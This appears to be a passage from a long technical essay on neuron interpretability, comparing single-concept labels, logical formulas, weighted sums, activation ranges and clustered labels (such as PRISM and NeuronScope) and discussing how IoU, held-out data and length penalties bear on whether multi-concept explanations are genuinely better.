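The beam search had missed the best formula for 9% of the neurons in ResNet-18, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet. The loss in IoU was small. The affected ResNet-18 neurons averaged 0.073 with beam search and 0.077 with the optimal formula. The earlier averages are therefore roughly right, but individual labels may be wrong, because the two formulas contained different concepts in about three-quarters of the affected ResNet-18 cases.

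Even formulas with the same concepts and the same IoU can mean different things. Beam search gave one neuron the label "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the neuron ignores ball pits in dining rooms. No photograph in the dataset shows a ball pit in a dining room, so this part of the label is untested. The optimal algorithm returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which applies the exception only to flowers, and the dataset does include flowers in dining rooms.

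### Concepts missing from the list

All these formulas can only use concepts that somebody has annotated. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) lets the user write the list of concepts instead. A segmentation model that takes text descriptions then marks where each concept appears in the images, and the search proceeds as before.

To check the machine-made outlines, La Rosa and Gilpin compared them with human annotations of ADE20K, using the same list of concepts. For the strongest activations, the average IoU was slightly higher with the machine-made outlines (0.079 against 0.070), but the labels from the two versions shared only 56% of their concepts. Sometimes the segmentation model was wrong, such as when it labeled vertical tanks as arcade machines. More often, the two versions used different words for much the same thing, such as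 "CD player" and "video player". The exact words in a formula depend a good deal on who or what annotated the images.

An open list also lets the user repair a label. One neuron seemed to respond to shop windows, but the list had no such concept, and its label consisted of related concepts such as "trade name" and "brand name". After the researchers added the missing concepts, the new label included some of them and had a higher IoU. Adding a poor concept should do little harm, since the search drops any concept that fits worse than the existing ones.

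A list of concepts that doesn't suit the network's task can produce irrelevant labels with high scores. La Rosa and Gilpin took a network that identifies bird species and searched for formulas using ADE20K's photographs and human annotations, which have little to do with birds. The search returned "pool table" with an IoU of 0.328, several times the average in Mu and Andreas's study. When 100 people rated how relevant the labels were to the bird task on a scale from 1 to 5, labels from this search averaged 1.51, while those based on bird photographs and a list suited to birds averaged 4.30.

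### Why a longer formula can always fit better

The main objection to all these methods is that they use the same score to choose a formula and to measure its quality. If the search keeps the shorter formulas as candidates, allowing one more concept can raise the best IoU but never lower it. La Rosa and Gilpin note that without a limit on length, their estimate of the highest reachable IoU would approach 1 for every neuron. A rise from 0.059 to 0.099 is therefore weak evidence that the longer formulas are better descriptions.

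Adding a particular term can still lower the score, as the invented neuron shows. Adding "or contracts" to "ships" raises IoU from 0.50 to 0.64. Suppose the neuron also fires on 40 of 400 passages about recipes. With "or recipes" added, the label covers 940 firings instead of 900, but the union (the denominator of IoU) grows from 1,400 passages to 1,760, so IoU drops to 940/1,760, or 0.53.

The general rule follows from the same arithmetic. Suppose the current label covers h firings and has a union of u passages, so its IoU is J = h/u. A new term adds n passages that the label didn't already include, and the neuron fires on k of them. These k passages were already part of the union, so the union grows by only n − k:

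new IoU = (h + k) / (u + n − k)

This is larger than h/u exactly when k/(n − k) is larger than J. In terms of the hit rate k/n, the share of the new passages on which the neuron fires, the condition is:

hit rate > J / (1 + J)

For "ships", J is 0.50, so a term must have a hit rate above 0.33 to raise it. Contracts have a hit rate of 0.60, so adding them raises J to 0.64. The threshold for "ships or contracts" is then 0.39, and adding recipes would lower J because their hit rate is only 0.10. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that the same threshold, half the best achievable F1 score, applies to classifiers in general.

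The threshold is low when the current label is poor. At the mean IoU for single concepts, 0.059, the threshold is 0.059/1.059, or about 0.056, so adding a term that is wrong 94% of the time still raises the score. Recipes would also pass this threshold. For image networks, "wrong" means that the neuron doesn't fire on that share of the concept's pixels, and a neuron may fire on only part of an object it detects. Even so, the weaker the first label, the more easily the search can raise its score by adding terms that have little to do with the neuron.

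The rule also explains the default labels. If a neuron fires at random on a share p of all pixels, every concept has a hit rate of about p. For a label that covers a share q of the pixels, J/(1 + J) is pq/(p + q), which is always less than p. Every new term therefore raises IoU, and terms that cover more pixels, such as the common colours black, blue and grey, raise it more. Lipton and colleagues proved the matching result for F1, that a classifier with no information about the examples gets the best expected score by answering yes to all of them.

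Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco (2021), in *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units*, checked the longer formulas with a different score, detection accuracy, which is the share of images containing the labelled concept in which the neuron fires on that concept. In ResNet-18, the three-concept formula had a higher IoU than the single concept for 99.8% of neurons, but a higher detection accuracy for only 43%. In AlexNet, the figures were 100% and 61%. As formulas grew to ten concepts, average IoU generally rose and average detection accuracy generally fell.

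La Rosa and colleagues later compared one-concept and three-concept labels for ResNet-18 on several measures at once:

| Average over neurons | One concept | Three concepts |
|---|---|---|
| IoU | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Share of the neuron's firing that the label covers | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Share of the labelled area on which the neuron fires | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Share of images fitting the label in which the neuron fires on the labelled area | 0.58 | 0.53 |

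IoU rose by more than half, while the other measures hardly changed. La Rosa and colleagues attribute the higher IoU to the formula's length.

Detection accuracy has the opposite bias. If two concepts never appear in the same image, the detection accuracy of "A or B" is a weighted average of the accuracies of A and B, so it can't exceed the higher one. For the invented neuron, the corresponding figure is 0.75 for "ships" and 0.69 for "ships or contracts", even though the longer label is correct. The 43% is therefore not a fair estimate of how many neurons need more than one concept.

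A third score leads to a similar problem. In *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023) choose formulas by AUC, the probability that a random image with the concept activates the neuron more strongly than a random image without it. AUC requires only labels for whole images, not outlines within them. Single, narrow concepts tended to get the highest AUC, so the researchers set a minimum share of images that a label must cover. One neuron's narrow label, "recreational vehicle, trailer truck or garbage truck", fitted 0.3% of images and had an AUC of 0.96. When they required at least 1%, they got a broader label about public transport and motor vehicles other than cars, which fitted 1.6% of images and had an AUC of 0.82. AUC also failed the tests by Oikarinen and colleagues that IoU passed. Replacing IoU is therefore not a simple way to avoid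 its preference for long formulas.

### Held-out data and penalties for length

The usual way to guard against a formula that fits by luck is to test it on data the search did not use. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend this for all explanations of units. It matters more for formulas than for single concepts, because the search tries so many formulas.

Suppose a label has an IoU of 0.059, and the neuron fires on 1% of the passages outside it, whatever their subject. Suppose also that the search tests 1,000 irrelevant concepts, each found in 20 of these passages. A concept passes the threshold of 0.056 if the neuron fires on at least two of its 20 passages, and the probability of this happening by chance is about 1.7%. About 17 of the 1,000 concepts will therefore appear to improve the label. In new text, the neuron will fire on only about 1% of the passages for each of these concepts, so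 a label that includes them will score worse than it did in the search.

Bykov and colleagues offer a significance test for the same problem. They note that the small IoU scores in this field may be due to chance, and they calculate how likely a difference in activation between images with and without a concept would be if the neuron and the concept were unrelated. A poor label for one neuron had a p-value of 0.35, while the labels from their search all had p-values below 0.005. But a search through 33,000 irrelevant formulas would find about 1,650 with a p-value below 0.05. The test is more convincing if researchers run it on images that the search hasn't used.

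Testing on held-out data won't remove a term that is weak but real. If the neuron fires on 7% of passages about some concept, in both old and new text, adding the concept to a label with an IoU of 0.059 will raise the score on both. A reader may still prefer the label without it. Leaving it out calls for a penalty on length, which is common in other kinds of explanation. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), which introduced a popular method for explaining individual predictions, chooses the explanation that minimizes the sum of how badly it fits and how complex it is.

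The simplest penalty for formula length subtracts a fixed amount from IoU for each concept. In the sports-field example, going from one concept to three added 0.07 to IoU, or 0.035 per concept. The next seven added 0.05 in total, or about 0.007 each. With a penalty of 0.01 per concept, the three-concept label would score higher than the ten-concept one. However, the size of the penalty is arbitrary. Makinwa and colleagues avoid choosing one by stopping the search when detection accuracy no longer improves. Under this rule, 245 of the 512 neurons in ResNet-18 kept a single concept and the rest got formulas of various lengths.

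Another option is to let readers judge each description length. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) uses rules to describe features in a language model's attention layers, which carry information from one token to another. A typical rule is that "Vancouver" followed later by "speaks" promotes "English", and other rules depend on the absence of a token. The paper plots precision and recall separately against the number of terms, which shows what longer descriptions gain and lose.

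Description length is a less arbitrary penalty. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) measures an explanation by the number of bits needed to transmit it, and selects the shortest one whose error stays below a chosen limit. The paper applies this to sparse autoencoders, but the same measure can be applied to formulas. Picking one of 1,105 concepts takes about 10 bits, and choosing between "or", "and" and "and not" takes about 1.6, so each extra term adds roughly 12 bits. A good term makes the neuron's firings more predictable, so they take fewer bits to record (an event with probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits).

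Suppose the neuron fires on 10% of passages that fit the current label and 1% of all others, and it fires on 2 of 20 passages that fit a new concept. Recording those 20 outcomes takes about 13.5 bits at the 1% rate and 9.4 bits at the 10% rate. Adding the concept to the label would save about 4 bits but make the label 12 bits longer, so the concept is left out. If the neuron fired on 20 of 200 such passages, the saving would be about 42 bits and the concept would be added. The hit rate is the same in both cases, but the second has ten times as much evidence, and IoU doesn't reflect that difference.

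The number of bits still depends on the list of concepts. If ADE20K had an annotation for "sports field", one concept could replace most of the ten in that neuron's formula. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) deals with this by splitting an explanation's complexity into two parts. One is the complexity of describing how the pieces fit together, which is the same for everyone, and the other is the effort of interpreting each piece, which depends on the reader. A long formula may therefore mean only that the list lacks a word, and a researcher with an open vocabulary can add that word instead of another "or".

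## Mixture explanations: shares, weights and activation ranges

Formulas with "and", "or" and "not" treat a neuron as either firing or silent. But its activation is a number, and two concepts joined by "or" can produce very different numbers. A mixture explanation can also give the share of firings each concept accounts for, how strong those firings are, and the activation levels at which each concept appears.

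### What the numbers add to "or"

Suppose the invented neuron has an activation of 8 when it fires on a passage about ships and 2 when it fires on anything else. Contracts still account for 30% of its firings, but only 11% of its total activation (300 × 2 = 600 out of 5,600). The neuron fires on 75% of ship passages and 60% of contract passages, so its average activation is 0.75 × 8 = 6 over all ship passages and 0.60 × 2 = 1.2 over all contract passages.

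We can use these averages as weights and compare three labels by how well they predict the neuron's activation on all 100,000 passages. To compute the IoU below for the weighted label, we count any prediction above zero as a firing.

| Label | IoU | Correlation with the true activation |
|---|---|---|
| ships | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| ships or contracts | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| 6 × ships + 1.2 × contracts | 0.64 | 0.86 |

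Adding "or contracts" makes the label better at predicting whether the neuron fires but worse at predicting how strongly, because an unweighted "or" gives contracts the same weight as ships. The weights correct this, but the weighted label still scores only slightly higher than "ships" alone, because a concept that causes weak firings adds little to the correlation. The second concept is worth including only if weak firings matter.

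### How much the strongest activations matter

In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Tuomas Oikarinen and Tsui-Wei Weng measured how much of a neuron's effect comes from its highest activations in ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. They set one neuron at a time to zero and recorded how much the network's accuracy and loss changed on each of 50,000 photographs. They then ranked the photographs by the neuron's activation and calculated what share of its total effect came from those at the top.

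| Photographs with the highest activations | Average share of the neuron's effect |
|---|---|
| top 0.03% (15 photographs) | 0.26% |
| top 0.2% (100 photographs) | 1.5% |
| top 2% | 10% |
| top 10% | 31% |
| top 50% | 77% |

A photograph in the top 100 has seven or eight times the average effect, but 100 photographs are too few to account for much of the total. One popular labelling method uses only the top 15.

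These totals ignore whether each change helped or hurt the network, so many small changes in no consistent direction would also add up. The result shows that weaker activations affect the output, but not that any concept explains them. La Rosa and colleagues got default labels for most of the weakest ranges, which suggests that some of these activations have no simple description.

### Linear explanations

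Oikarinen and Weng describe each neuron by a weighted sum of concepts, fitted to its whole range of activations. One of their labels reads:

2.12 × lemur + 1.19 × beverage + 0.36 × mammal + 0.44

The last number, 0.44, is a constant that applies to every photograph. A lemur is also a mammal, so the predicted activation for a photograph of one is 2.12 + 0.36 + 0.44 = 2.92. The prediction is 1.63 for a drink, 0.80 for a dog and 0.44 for a picture of none of these. The explanation "lemur, beverage or mammal" would lose that order and would suggest that the neuron responds to dogs as much as to lemurs.

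The program finds the weights in four steps:

1. It estimates the probability that each concept is present in each photograph, using either human labels or SigLIP, a model that measures how well a text fits an image.
2. It fits weights to 70% of the photographs, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero.
3. It builds a short label from the concepts with the largest weights. It adds whichever one most improves the correlation on another 10% of the photographs, and stops at ten concepts or when no addition improves the correlation by more than 0.02.
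4. It scores the finished label on the remaining 20%.

This design tests explanations on held-out data and penalizes each extra concept, two safeguards that most searches for formulas lack. It also finds second roles that labels based on top activations miss. For example, neuron 136 in ResNet-50 responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. Three older methods labelled another neuron "aquarium", "screen" and "digital signs and fire signs", while the weighted sum included coral reefs, fish and digital clocks.

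To score the labels, the researchers used a larger SigLIP model to detect which concepts were present in each new photograph, then compared the weighted sum with the neuron's real activation. For neurons in the last layer of ResNet-50, the average correlation was 0.38, with 4.7 concepts per label, compared with 0.19 for the best single-concept method. On a version of OpenAI's replacement test, in which predicted activations replace the real ones, the weighted sums scored 0.07 out of 1 and the best single-concept method scored 0.02, so even the multi-concept labels miss most of what the neuron does.

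The doubled correlation also overstates what the extra concepts contribute, because the methods differ in other ways. Related SigLIP models generated and graded the weighted sums. With a grader from another family, the scores were 0.30 and 0.17. The older methods are also designed to describe only the top activations, but the test covers all of them.

In two vision transformers, the weighted sums averaged fewer than two concepts but still scored 0.35 against 0.17 and 0.22 against 0.05. Much of that advantage probably came from picking a better concept rather than listing more. The effect of adding one concept is clearest in a version with fixed-length labels, where going from four concepts to five in ResNet-50 raised the correlation from 0.355 to 0.377.

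A weighted sum also combines how often a concept makes the neuron fire with how strongly it fires. The weight of 6 for ships could describe a neuron that always activates at 6 on ships, or one that activates at 8 three-quarters of the time and at 0 otherwise. A reader who sees an activation of 2 can't tell from the weights that the passage is probably about a contract.

### Assigning concepts to activation ranges

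Ranges answer that question directly. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, studied language models on texts that people had already sorted into categories, such as news stories about business, sports, science and technology, or world events. Their neurons are single entries in a layer's list of activations, which can be positive or negative. For each neuron and category, they computed the mean activation, μ, and the standard deviation, σ, which measures how widely the activations spread around the mean. The range for the category is

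μ − 2.5σ to μ + 2.5σ

The activations for each category roughly followed a bell curve, and a range of this width covers about 98.8% of such a curve. On technology stories, one neuron in a Llama model had typical activations for those about computer chips. Its higher activations came from stories that touched on business, such as subscription plans, and its lower ones from stories that touched on sports or world events.

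Ranges this wide often overlap. Suppose a neuron's activations average 8 on ships and 2 on contracts, both with a standard deviation of 2. The range for ships is then 3 to 13, which also includes about 31% of the contract passages. Two ranges of this kind overlap unless their means are at least five standard deviations apart. When they overlap, the reader also needs the shares. In this example, an activation of 5 is equally typical of both subjects, so if ship passages are twice as common as contract passages, the odds are two to one in favour of ships.

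Haider and colleagues found limited overlap between categories in the neurons that responded most strongly to a category, and more overlap in the other neurons. In GPT-2, the categories overlapped heavily in early layers and began to separate around layers 5 and 6.

They tested the ranges by trying to erase one category from a model without harming the rest. They took a large group of neurons in the next-to-last layer and set each one to zero, either on every input or only when its activation fell within the category's range. On a task with 14 categories of encyclopedia article, both methods cut GPT-2's accuracy on the chosen category by about 80 percentage points. Accuracy on the other categories fell by 15 points when they zeroed the neurons on every input and by 1.5 points when they used ranges.

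The effect on the chosen category is similar by design, because the range covers nearly all of that category's activations. The damage to other categories shows how often their activations fall in the same range. In the Llama model, they often did. On the same task, accuracy on the other categories still fell by 66 points with ranges, compared with 91 with whole neurons. Ranges did more damage than whole neurons on one measure for GPT-2, whose confidence in the other kinds of news story fell by 22 points with ranges and 16 with whole neurons.

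Any narrower intervention would produce part of the improvement, because zeroing fewer activations does less damage, so randomly placed ranges of the same width would be a useful baseline. The test also measures control more than description. It shows that ranges help separate categories a researcher has already chosen, but not that a reader could use them to predict the neuron's activation on other kinds of text.

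### Sorting texts into clusters and labelling each one

Linear explanations and ranges both need a list of concepts in advance. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, start from the texts that activate a unit and have a language model name the concepts. Their method, PRISM, has three steps:

1. It runs excerpts of web text through the model and picks 1,000 of them, spread across the top 1% of the unit's activations.
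2. A second model turns each excerpt into a list of numbers, such that similar texts get similar numbers. A standard clustering method, k-means, then sorts the excerpts into five groups.
3. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a large language model from Google, reads the 20 most strongly activating excerpts from each group, with the most active tokens in brackets, and writes a short label for what they share.

OpenAI listed one GPT-2 XL neuron as possibly responding to a single concept, but PRISM's labels for it included quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles. Counting the excerpts grouped under each label would give that label's share, though only of the top 1% of activations.

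To score a label, Kopf and colleagues had Gemini write ten texts that fit it and compared them with 1,000 random texts, using AUC to measure how often a fitting text activated the unit more strongly than a random one. A useless label should score about 0.5. They tested about 60 units in each of four models and reported both the best score among a unit's five labels and the average of all five. The single-label scores below are for OpenAI's labels on GPT-2 XL and Gur-Arieh and colleagues' labels on the other three models.

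| Units | PRISM, best of five | PRISM, average of five | Single label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 Small features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma Scope features | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

### Why the best of five needs its own baseline

For GPT-2 XL, PRISM's best label scores far higher than OpenAI's single label, but its average label scores no better, so the conclusion depends on which PRISM score is used.

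The more labels are scored, the higher the best score tends to be, even if none of them describes the unit. Suppose a useless label's AUC is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7. One such label scores 0.5 on average, while the best of five scores 0.3 + 0.4 × 5/6 ≈ 0.63 on average.

Kopf and colleagues measured this effect by giving each GPT-2 XL neuron five labels that PRISM had written for other neurons. The average score fell to 0.52, close to chance, but the best of the five labels still scored 0.65, as high as OpenAI's single label for the correct neuron.

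A fairer comparison subtracts the matching baseline from each score. PRISM's best label scores 0.20 above its baseline (0.85 − 0.65). OpenAI's single label scores about 0.12 above its baseline (0.64 − 0.52), if we assume one reassigned PRISM label is a fair baseline for it. PRISM's lead then shrinks from 0.21 to about 0.08. All of these averages except the 0.52 have margins of error of 0.06 to 0.09, so the 0.08 lead is uncertain.

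The best score is also of little use to most readers, because it shows whether the list contains at least one good label, but a reader who receives five labels doesn't know which one is good. A researcher could use the scores to discard the weak labels, but would then have to test the rest on new texts, because some of them will have scored well by luck.

The average is a better guide to how far a reader can trust the list, but it may undervalue PRISM in one respect. If each of the five labels is as accurate as OpenAI's single label, and they name different triggers, the list covers more of the neuron's firings. Wider coverage is the main reason to write a mixture, but AUC doesn't measure it, because it only tests whether texts that fit a label activate the neuron.

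PRISM is also of little use for weaker activations, which matter most to the case for linear explanations. When the researchers drew excerpts from the bottom quarter of a GPT-2 XL neuron's activations instead of the top 1%, the best label scored 0.69, barely above the 0.65 for reassigned labels and the 0.68 for labels of random groups of unrelated sentences.

### How many labels a unit should get

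PRISM always writes five labels, even for a unit that responds to one concept. For one neuron, nearly all five were about units of time. Kopf and colleagues measure how similar the labels are to one another and treat high similarity as a sign that the unit has a single concept. The reader still has to read five labels to learn that one concept. If a neuron has eight triggers, PRISM has to fit them into five groups.

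Dissimilar labels can mean that a unit has several triggers or that the labels are wrong. In Llama, the five labels for a neuron were often almost as dissimilar as labels picked at random, which the researchers take as a sign of more varied neurons. But the labels for these neurons had an average AUC of 0.52, where 0.5 is chance, so many of the labels may not describe their neurons.

In the only human check, one co-author labelled the groups of excerpts for six units without seeing PRISM's labels, and rated how varied each unit's concepts were. The ratings agreed well with the similarity measure, but ratings of six units by one co-author can't establish that the measure works in general.

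Other methods let the number of labels vary. *SPICE* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) studies image networks and determines the number of groups for each neuron automatically, so a neuron with one concept need not get five labels. *PURE* (Dreyer, 2024) groups a neuron's firings by the computation that produced them instead of by how similar the inputs look.

*NeuronScope* applies the idea to language models, but groups statements about the neuron instead of the texts themselves. GPT-4o reads the texts that activate a neuron most strongly, drafts several broad explanations, and splits these explanations into simple statements such as "This neuron activates when it encounters the symbol '#'". A clustering method with no preset number of groups gathers similar statements, and the statement closest to the centre of each group becomes its label. GPT-4o then rewrites each label in up to five rounds,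 producing eight versions per round, and keeps the version that best predicts the neuron's activations.

Neurons averaged between 4.5 and 5.5 labels in Llama-3.1-8B and between 2.2 and 2.5 in two smaller models. These averages may be higher than for typical neurons, because the researchers chose the 200 neurons in each layer that fired most often. The labels can also overlap. One neuron was labeled with the place name "Rolla", towns linked to notable institutions, and the names of any towns or cities. Each later label includes the one before it, so the three may describe one concept at different levels of generality.

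Rewriting raised the correlation between predicted and true activations by 0.05 to 0.10, for example from 0.45 to 0.51 in one layer of Llama. The lists had the same number of labels before and after rewriting, so the scores show that rewriting helps, but not that several labels are better than one. The comparison with an older single-label method gives example descriptions but no scores. Keeping the best of eight versions in each round can also inflate the result, in the same way as PRISM's best of five, unless the final test uses texts that were not used to choose the versions.

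### What remains of the gain

Each of these comparisons changes something besides the number of concepts. A fair test would use the same model and the same texts to produce single labels and mixtures, with the same number of attempts at each. It would choose the best label and the best mixture on one set of texts, then score them on another. The whole mixture should be scored as a single prediction, so for the invented neuron the test would score "6 × ships + 1.2 × contracts" on all passages, rather than score "ships" and "contracts" separately and report the better one.

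Such a test needs a lot of text, because the smaller parts of a mixture are rare. If a concept accounts for 10% of the invented neuron's firings, the neuron fires on it in only one of every 1,000 passages.

For neurons, the evidence points to a modest gain in faithfulness. Linear explanations provide the better evidence, because they predict the whole range of activations on held-out photographs. They roughly double a low correlation, but an unknown part of that increase comes from choosing concepts better, and a fifth concept raises the correlation by only about 0.02. PRISM's lead on GPT-2 XL is about 0.08 after correcting for its five attempts, and its average label has no lead.

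PRISM shows no gain on features from sparse autoencoders. Its best label ties with the single label on GPT-2 Small. On Gemma Scope, a set of autoencoders that Google trained on its Gemma 2 models, its best label scores 0.54 and the single label scores 0.58, even though PRISM has five attempts. PRISM's labels for Gemma Scope features were also the most similar to one another, as one would expect if most of these features had a single concept. But both scores are close to chance and their margins of error overlap, so the test may be poor at measuring these features. As written, the formula for AUC counts a tie as a failure, which would penalise a feature that does not activate on either text.

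Some features probably need mixture explanations. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) report in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* that automatic labels for features tend to be too broad and to ignore polysemanticity. Zhang and Wang evaluated hundreds of autoencoders and found that the features with the largest share of the total activation were systematically harder to explain than the rest. In a typical autoencoder with thousands of features, the ten that fire most often supply about 8% of the activation on each input, and in some autoencoders they supply over 30%. Averages that count every feature equally, like those in the PRISM comparison, give these few features very little weight.

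Better training may not remove polysemantic features, which respond to more than one concept, without making the autoencoder worse in other ways. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) proves that forcing features to be less polysemantic makes an autoencoder either less sparse or less accurate at reconstructing the original activations. In its simplified model, the best amount of polysemanticity for the autoencoder depends on how often concepts occur together in the training data. If ships and contracts often appear in the same texts, an autoencoder may do best with a feature that responds to both, and a faithful label for that feature has to mention both.

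## When several triggers count as one concept

A label such as "ships or contracts" may describe a unit with two separate triggers, or a unit with one trigger that nobody has a word for. Mu and Andreas found a neuron whose best three-concept formula was "cradle or autobus or fire escape". These objects have little in common, but the photographs all showed vertical rails. The list of concepts had no entry for rails, so the search approximated it with three objects that tend to have them.

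"Vertical rails" and the list lead to different predictions. If the neuron detects rails, it should fire on fences and prison bars, which the list leaves out, and ignore a cradle with solid sides, which the list includes. Testing the neuron on a few such pictures would show whether the "or" describes the neuron or only makes up for a concept missing from the vocabulary.

Sometimes a reader sees several unrelated triggers because they don't know the concept that unites them. A comment on *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes someone who has never heard of entropy studying a detector for it. The detector's reading goes up when a system gets warmer, but also when two separate gases mix, so the person concludes that the detector is polysemantic. The label "entropy" would be correct but would mean nothing to them, so a list of the triggers would be more useful until they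 learn the concept.

### Grue, jade and horses at night

Philosophers have argued for decades about when a description containing "or" names a real concept. Nelson Goodman's *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) shows that the word "or" alone doesn't settle the question. Goodman called a thing "grue" if it is green and examined before a chosen future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and so also grue. The same evidence seems to support both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the second implies that emeralds first examined after the date will be blue.

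Goodman argued that we can't reject "grue" for being an "or" in disguise, because whether it is one depends on which words we start with. Someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue if examined before the date, otherwise green) would need an "or" to define "green", as "grue if examined before the date, otherwise bleen".

For neurons, this means that the number of "or"s in a formula depends partly on the list of concepts, and that a researcher can't fix a disjunctive label just by coining a word. If we called any text about ships or contracts a "shontract" text, the invented neuron would have a one-word label with the same IoU as before, 0.64, but nobody would understand the neuron any better.

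Goodman called predicates like "green" projectible, because observed cases give us reason to expect the same of new ones. He thought predicates become projectible through a long record of use in successful predictions. Jaegwon Kim (1992) made a similar point with an ordinary word, "jade", which covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If every sample in a study happens to be jadeite, the results give us little reason to expect the same of nephrite. "Shontract" has the same fault, since fifty firings on ship passages are no reason to expect a firing on an employment contract. If the concept is rails, however, firings on cradles and buses are a reason to expect one on a fence. A researcher who thinks several triggers are one concept can therefore name that concept and test it on a kind of example that wasn't used to choose it.

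Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem, discussed in *A Theory of Content* (1990), is the problem of explaining how a thought can be mistaken. Horses cause people to think "horse", but a cow on a dark night can too. If a symbol means whatever causes it, this one means "horse or cow at night", and a person who takes a cow for a horse has made no mistake. People do make such mistakes, so a symbol can't simply mean everything that causes it.

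The usual scores for labels have the same problem. When the invented neuron fires on a contract, the IoU for the label "ships" goes down, even if the neuron is a ship detector and the firing is an error. A detector that often makes one kind of error will therefore tend to get a disjunctive label.

Fodor's solution was that errors depend on correct uses, but not the reverse. Cows set off "horse" only because horses do, so if horses stopped setting it off, cows would too, but horses would still set it off if cows stopped. Philosophers still dispute whether this works for human thought, but researchers can try something similar on a neuron. Suppose a neuron fires on ships, and also on some contracts because words such as "vessel" and "charter" activate the same earlier neurons as ships do. Switching off those earlier neurons should stop both kinds of firing, while switching off the neurons for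 legal language should leave the ship firings intact. If both predictions hold, "ships" is a reasonable label, with a note about the errors. If each kind of firing can be stopped without stopping the other, the neuron has two triggers.

Other philosophers, notably Ruth Millikan, look at how the rest of the system uses a signal. On this view, a neuron's meaning depends on what later layers do when it fires. If they use every firing as a sign of a ship, then firing on a contract is an error, however often it happens.

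In "The Role of Theories in Conceptual Coherence" (1985), the psychologists Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin argue that people use theories about how the world works to group things into concepts. Similarity alone isn't enough, because any two things are alike in endless ways. Plums and lawnmowers, for example, both weigh less than 10,000 kilograms, less than 10,001, and so on. A theory can connect things by explaining them. If a man jumps into a swimming pool with his clothes on, we may conclude that he is drunk because drunkenness would explain what he did, even though jumping into pools isn't part of the definition of drunkenness.

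A program that groups texts by similarity would classify a neuron that fires on slurred speech and on fully dressed swimmers as polysemantic. The two triggers belong together only for someone who knows that drunkenness can explain both. But people are so good at finding explanations that Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators usually found a pattern even for random directions in BERT. A theory that unites a neuron's triggers therefore needs to be tested, like "vertical rails", on examples that the theory predicts but the list of triggers does not.

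### Cammarata's estimate of 90%

A neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and researchers may have missed a single concept that covers both. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* gives the older view that, as far as anyone can tell, cats and cars share no feature that would explain this. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire who helped pioneer the study of individual neurons at OpenAI, now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape common to both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

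Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from October 2026, extends this argument to neurons in general. He counts positive and negative activations separately and calls each sign a pole of the neuron. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he estimates:

| What the neuron pole does | Share of poles |
|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | about 90% |
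| Two related jobs | about 7% |
| Not yet understood | about 2–4% |

In 2023, the OpenAI project that Cammarata started found about 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons interpretable by its loosest measure. The models and the labelling tools have changed since then, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the difference comes from the neurons themselves.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining cases that look polysemantic to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts with one trigger during training and develops related ones from it. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw the neuron only after training might describe it as "'iy' or 'do it yourself'" and assume that the network had combined the two at random.

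This history explains the "or", but the label still needs it, because a reader who sees only "iy" won't expect the neuron to fire on "do it yourself". Relatedness is also a loose standard, because a chain of small steps can connect almost anything. For example, reasonable steps could lead from "do it yourself" to home repairs, and from there to insurance claims.

The reason a neuron has several triggers affects how hard a researcher should look for a single word that covers them. If several concepts share the neuron because of superposition, there is no hidden concept to find, and the list is the true description. Many researchers still favour this explanation. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, write that each neuron contributes to several features in a way that depends on the context.

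Cammarata's evidence against the idea that unrelated concepts share neurons for lack of room comes mainly from image networks. He trained improved versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes. If the idea were right, the small versions should have had the strangest mixtures of concepts. Instead, their neurons covered broader concepts. For example, a small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, where a larger network had a neuron for each kind. With the improved design and the same size and training data, he found 99–100% of last-layer neurons easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original.

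Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, reaches a similar conclusion about language models with a different argument. She expects a kind of superposition in the residual stream, which needs compression much more, but not in the neurons, because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. Even if she is right, some neurons could still have unrelated triggers, since Bricken and colleagues' example of a single on-off neuron did not require superposition.

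Cammarata says his percentages depend on the thresholds chosen. One threshold is how strong an activation must be to count, and lowering it adds more related triggers. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines, and a neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him.

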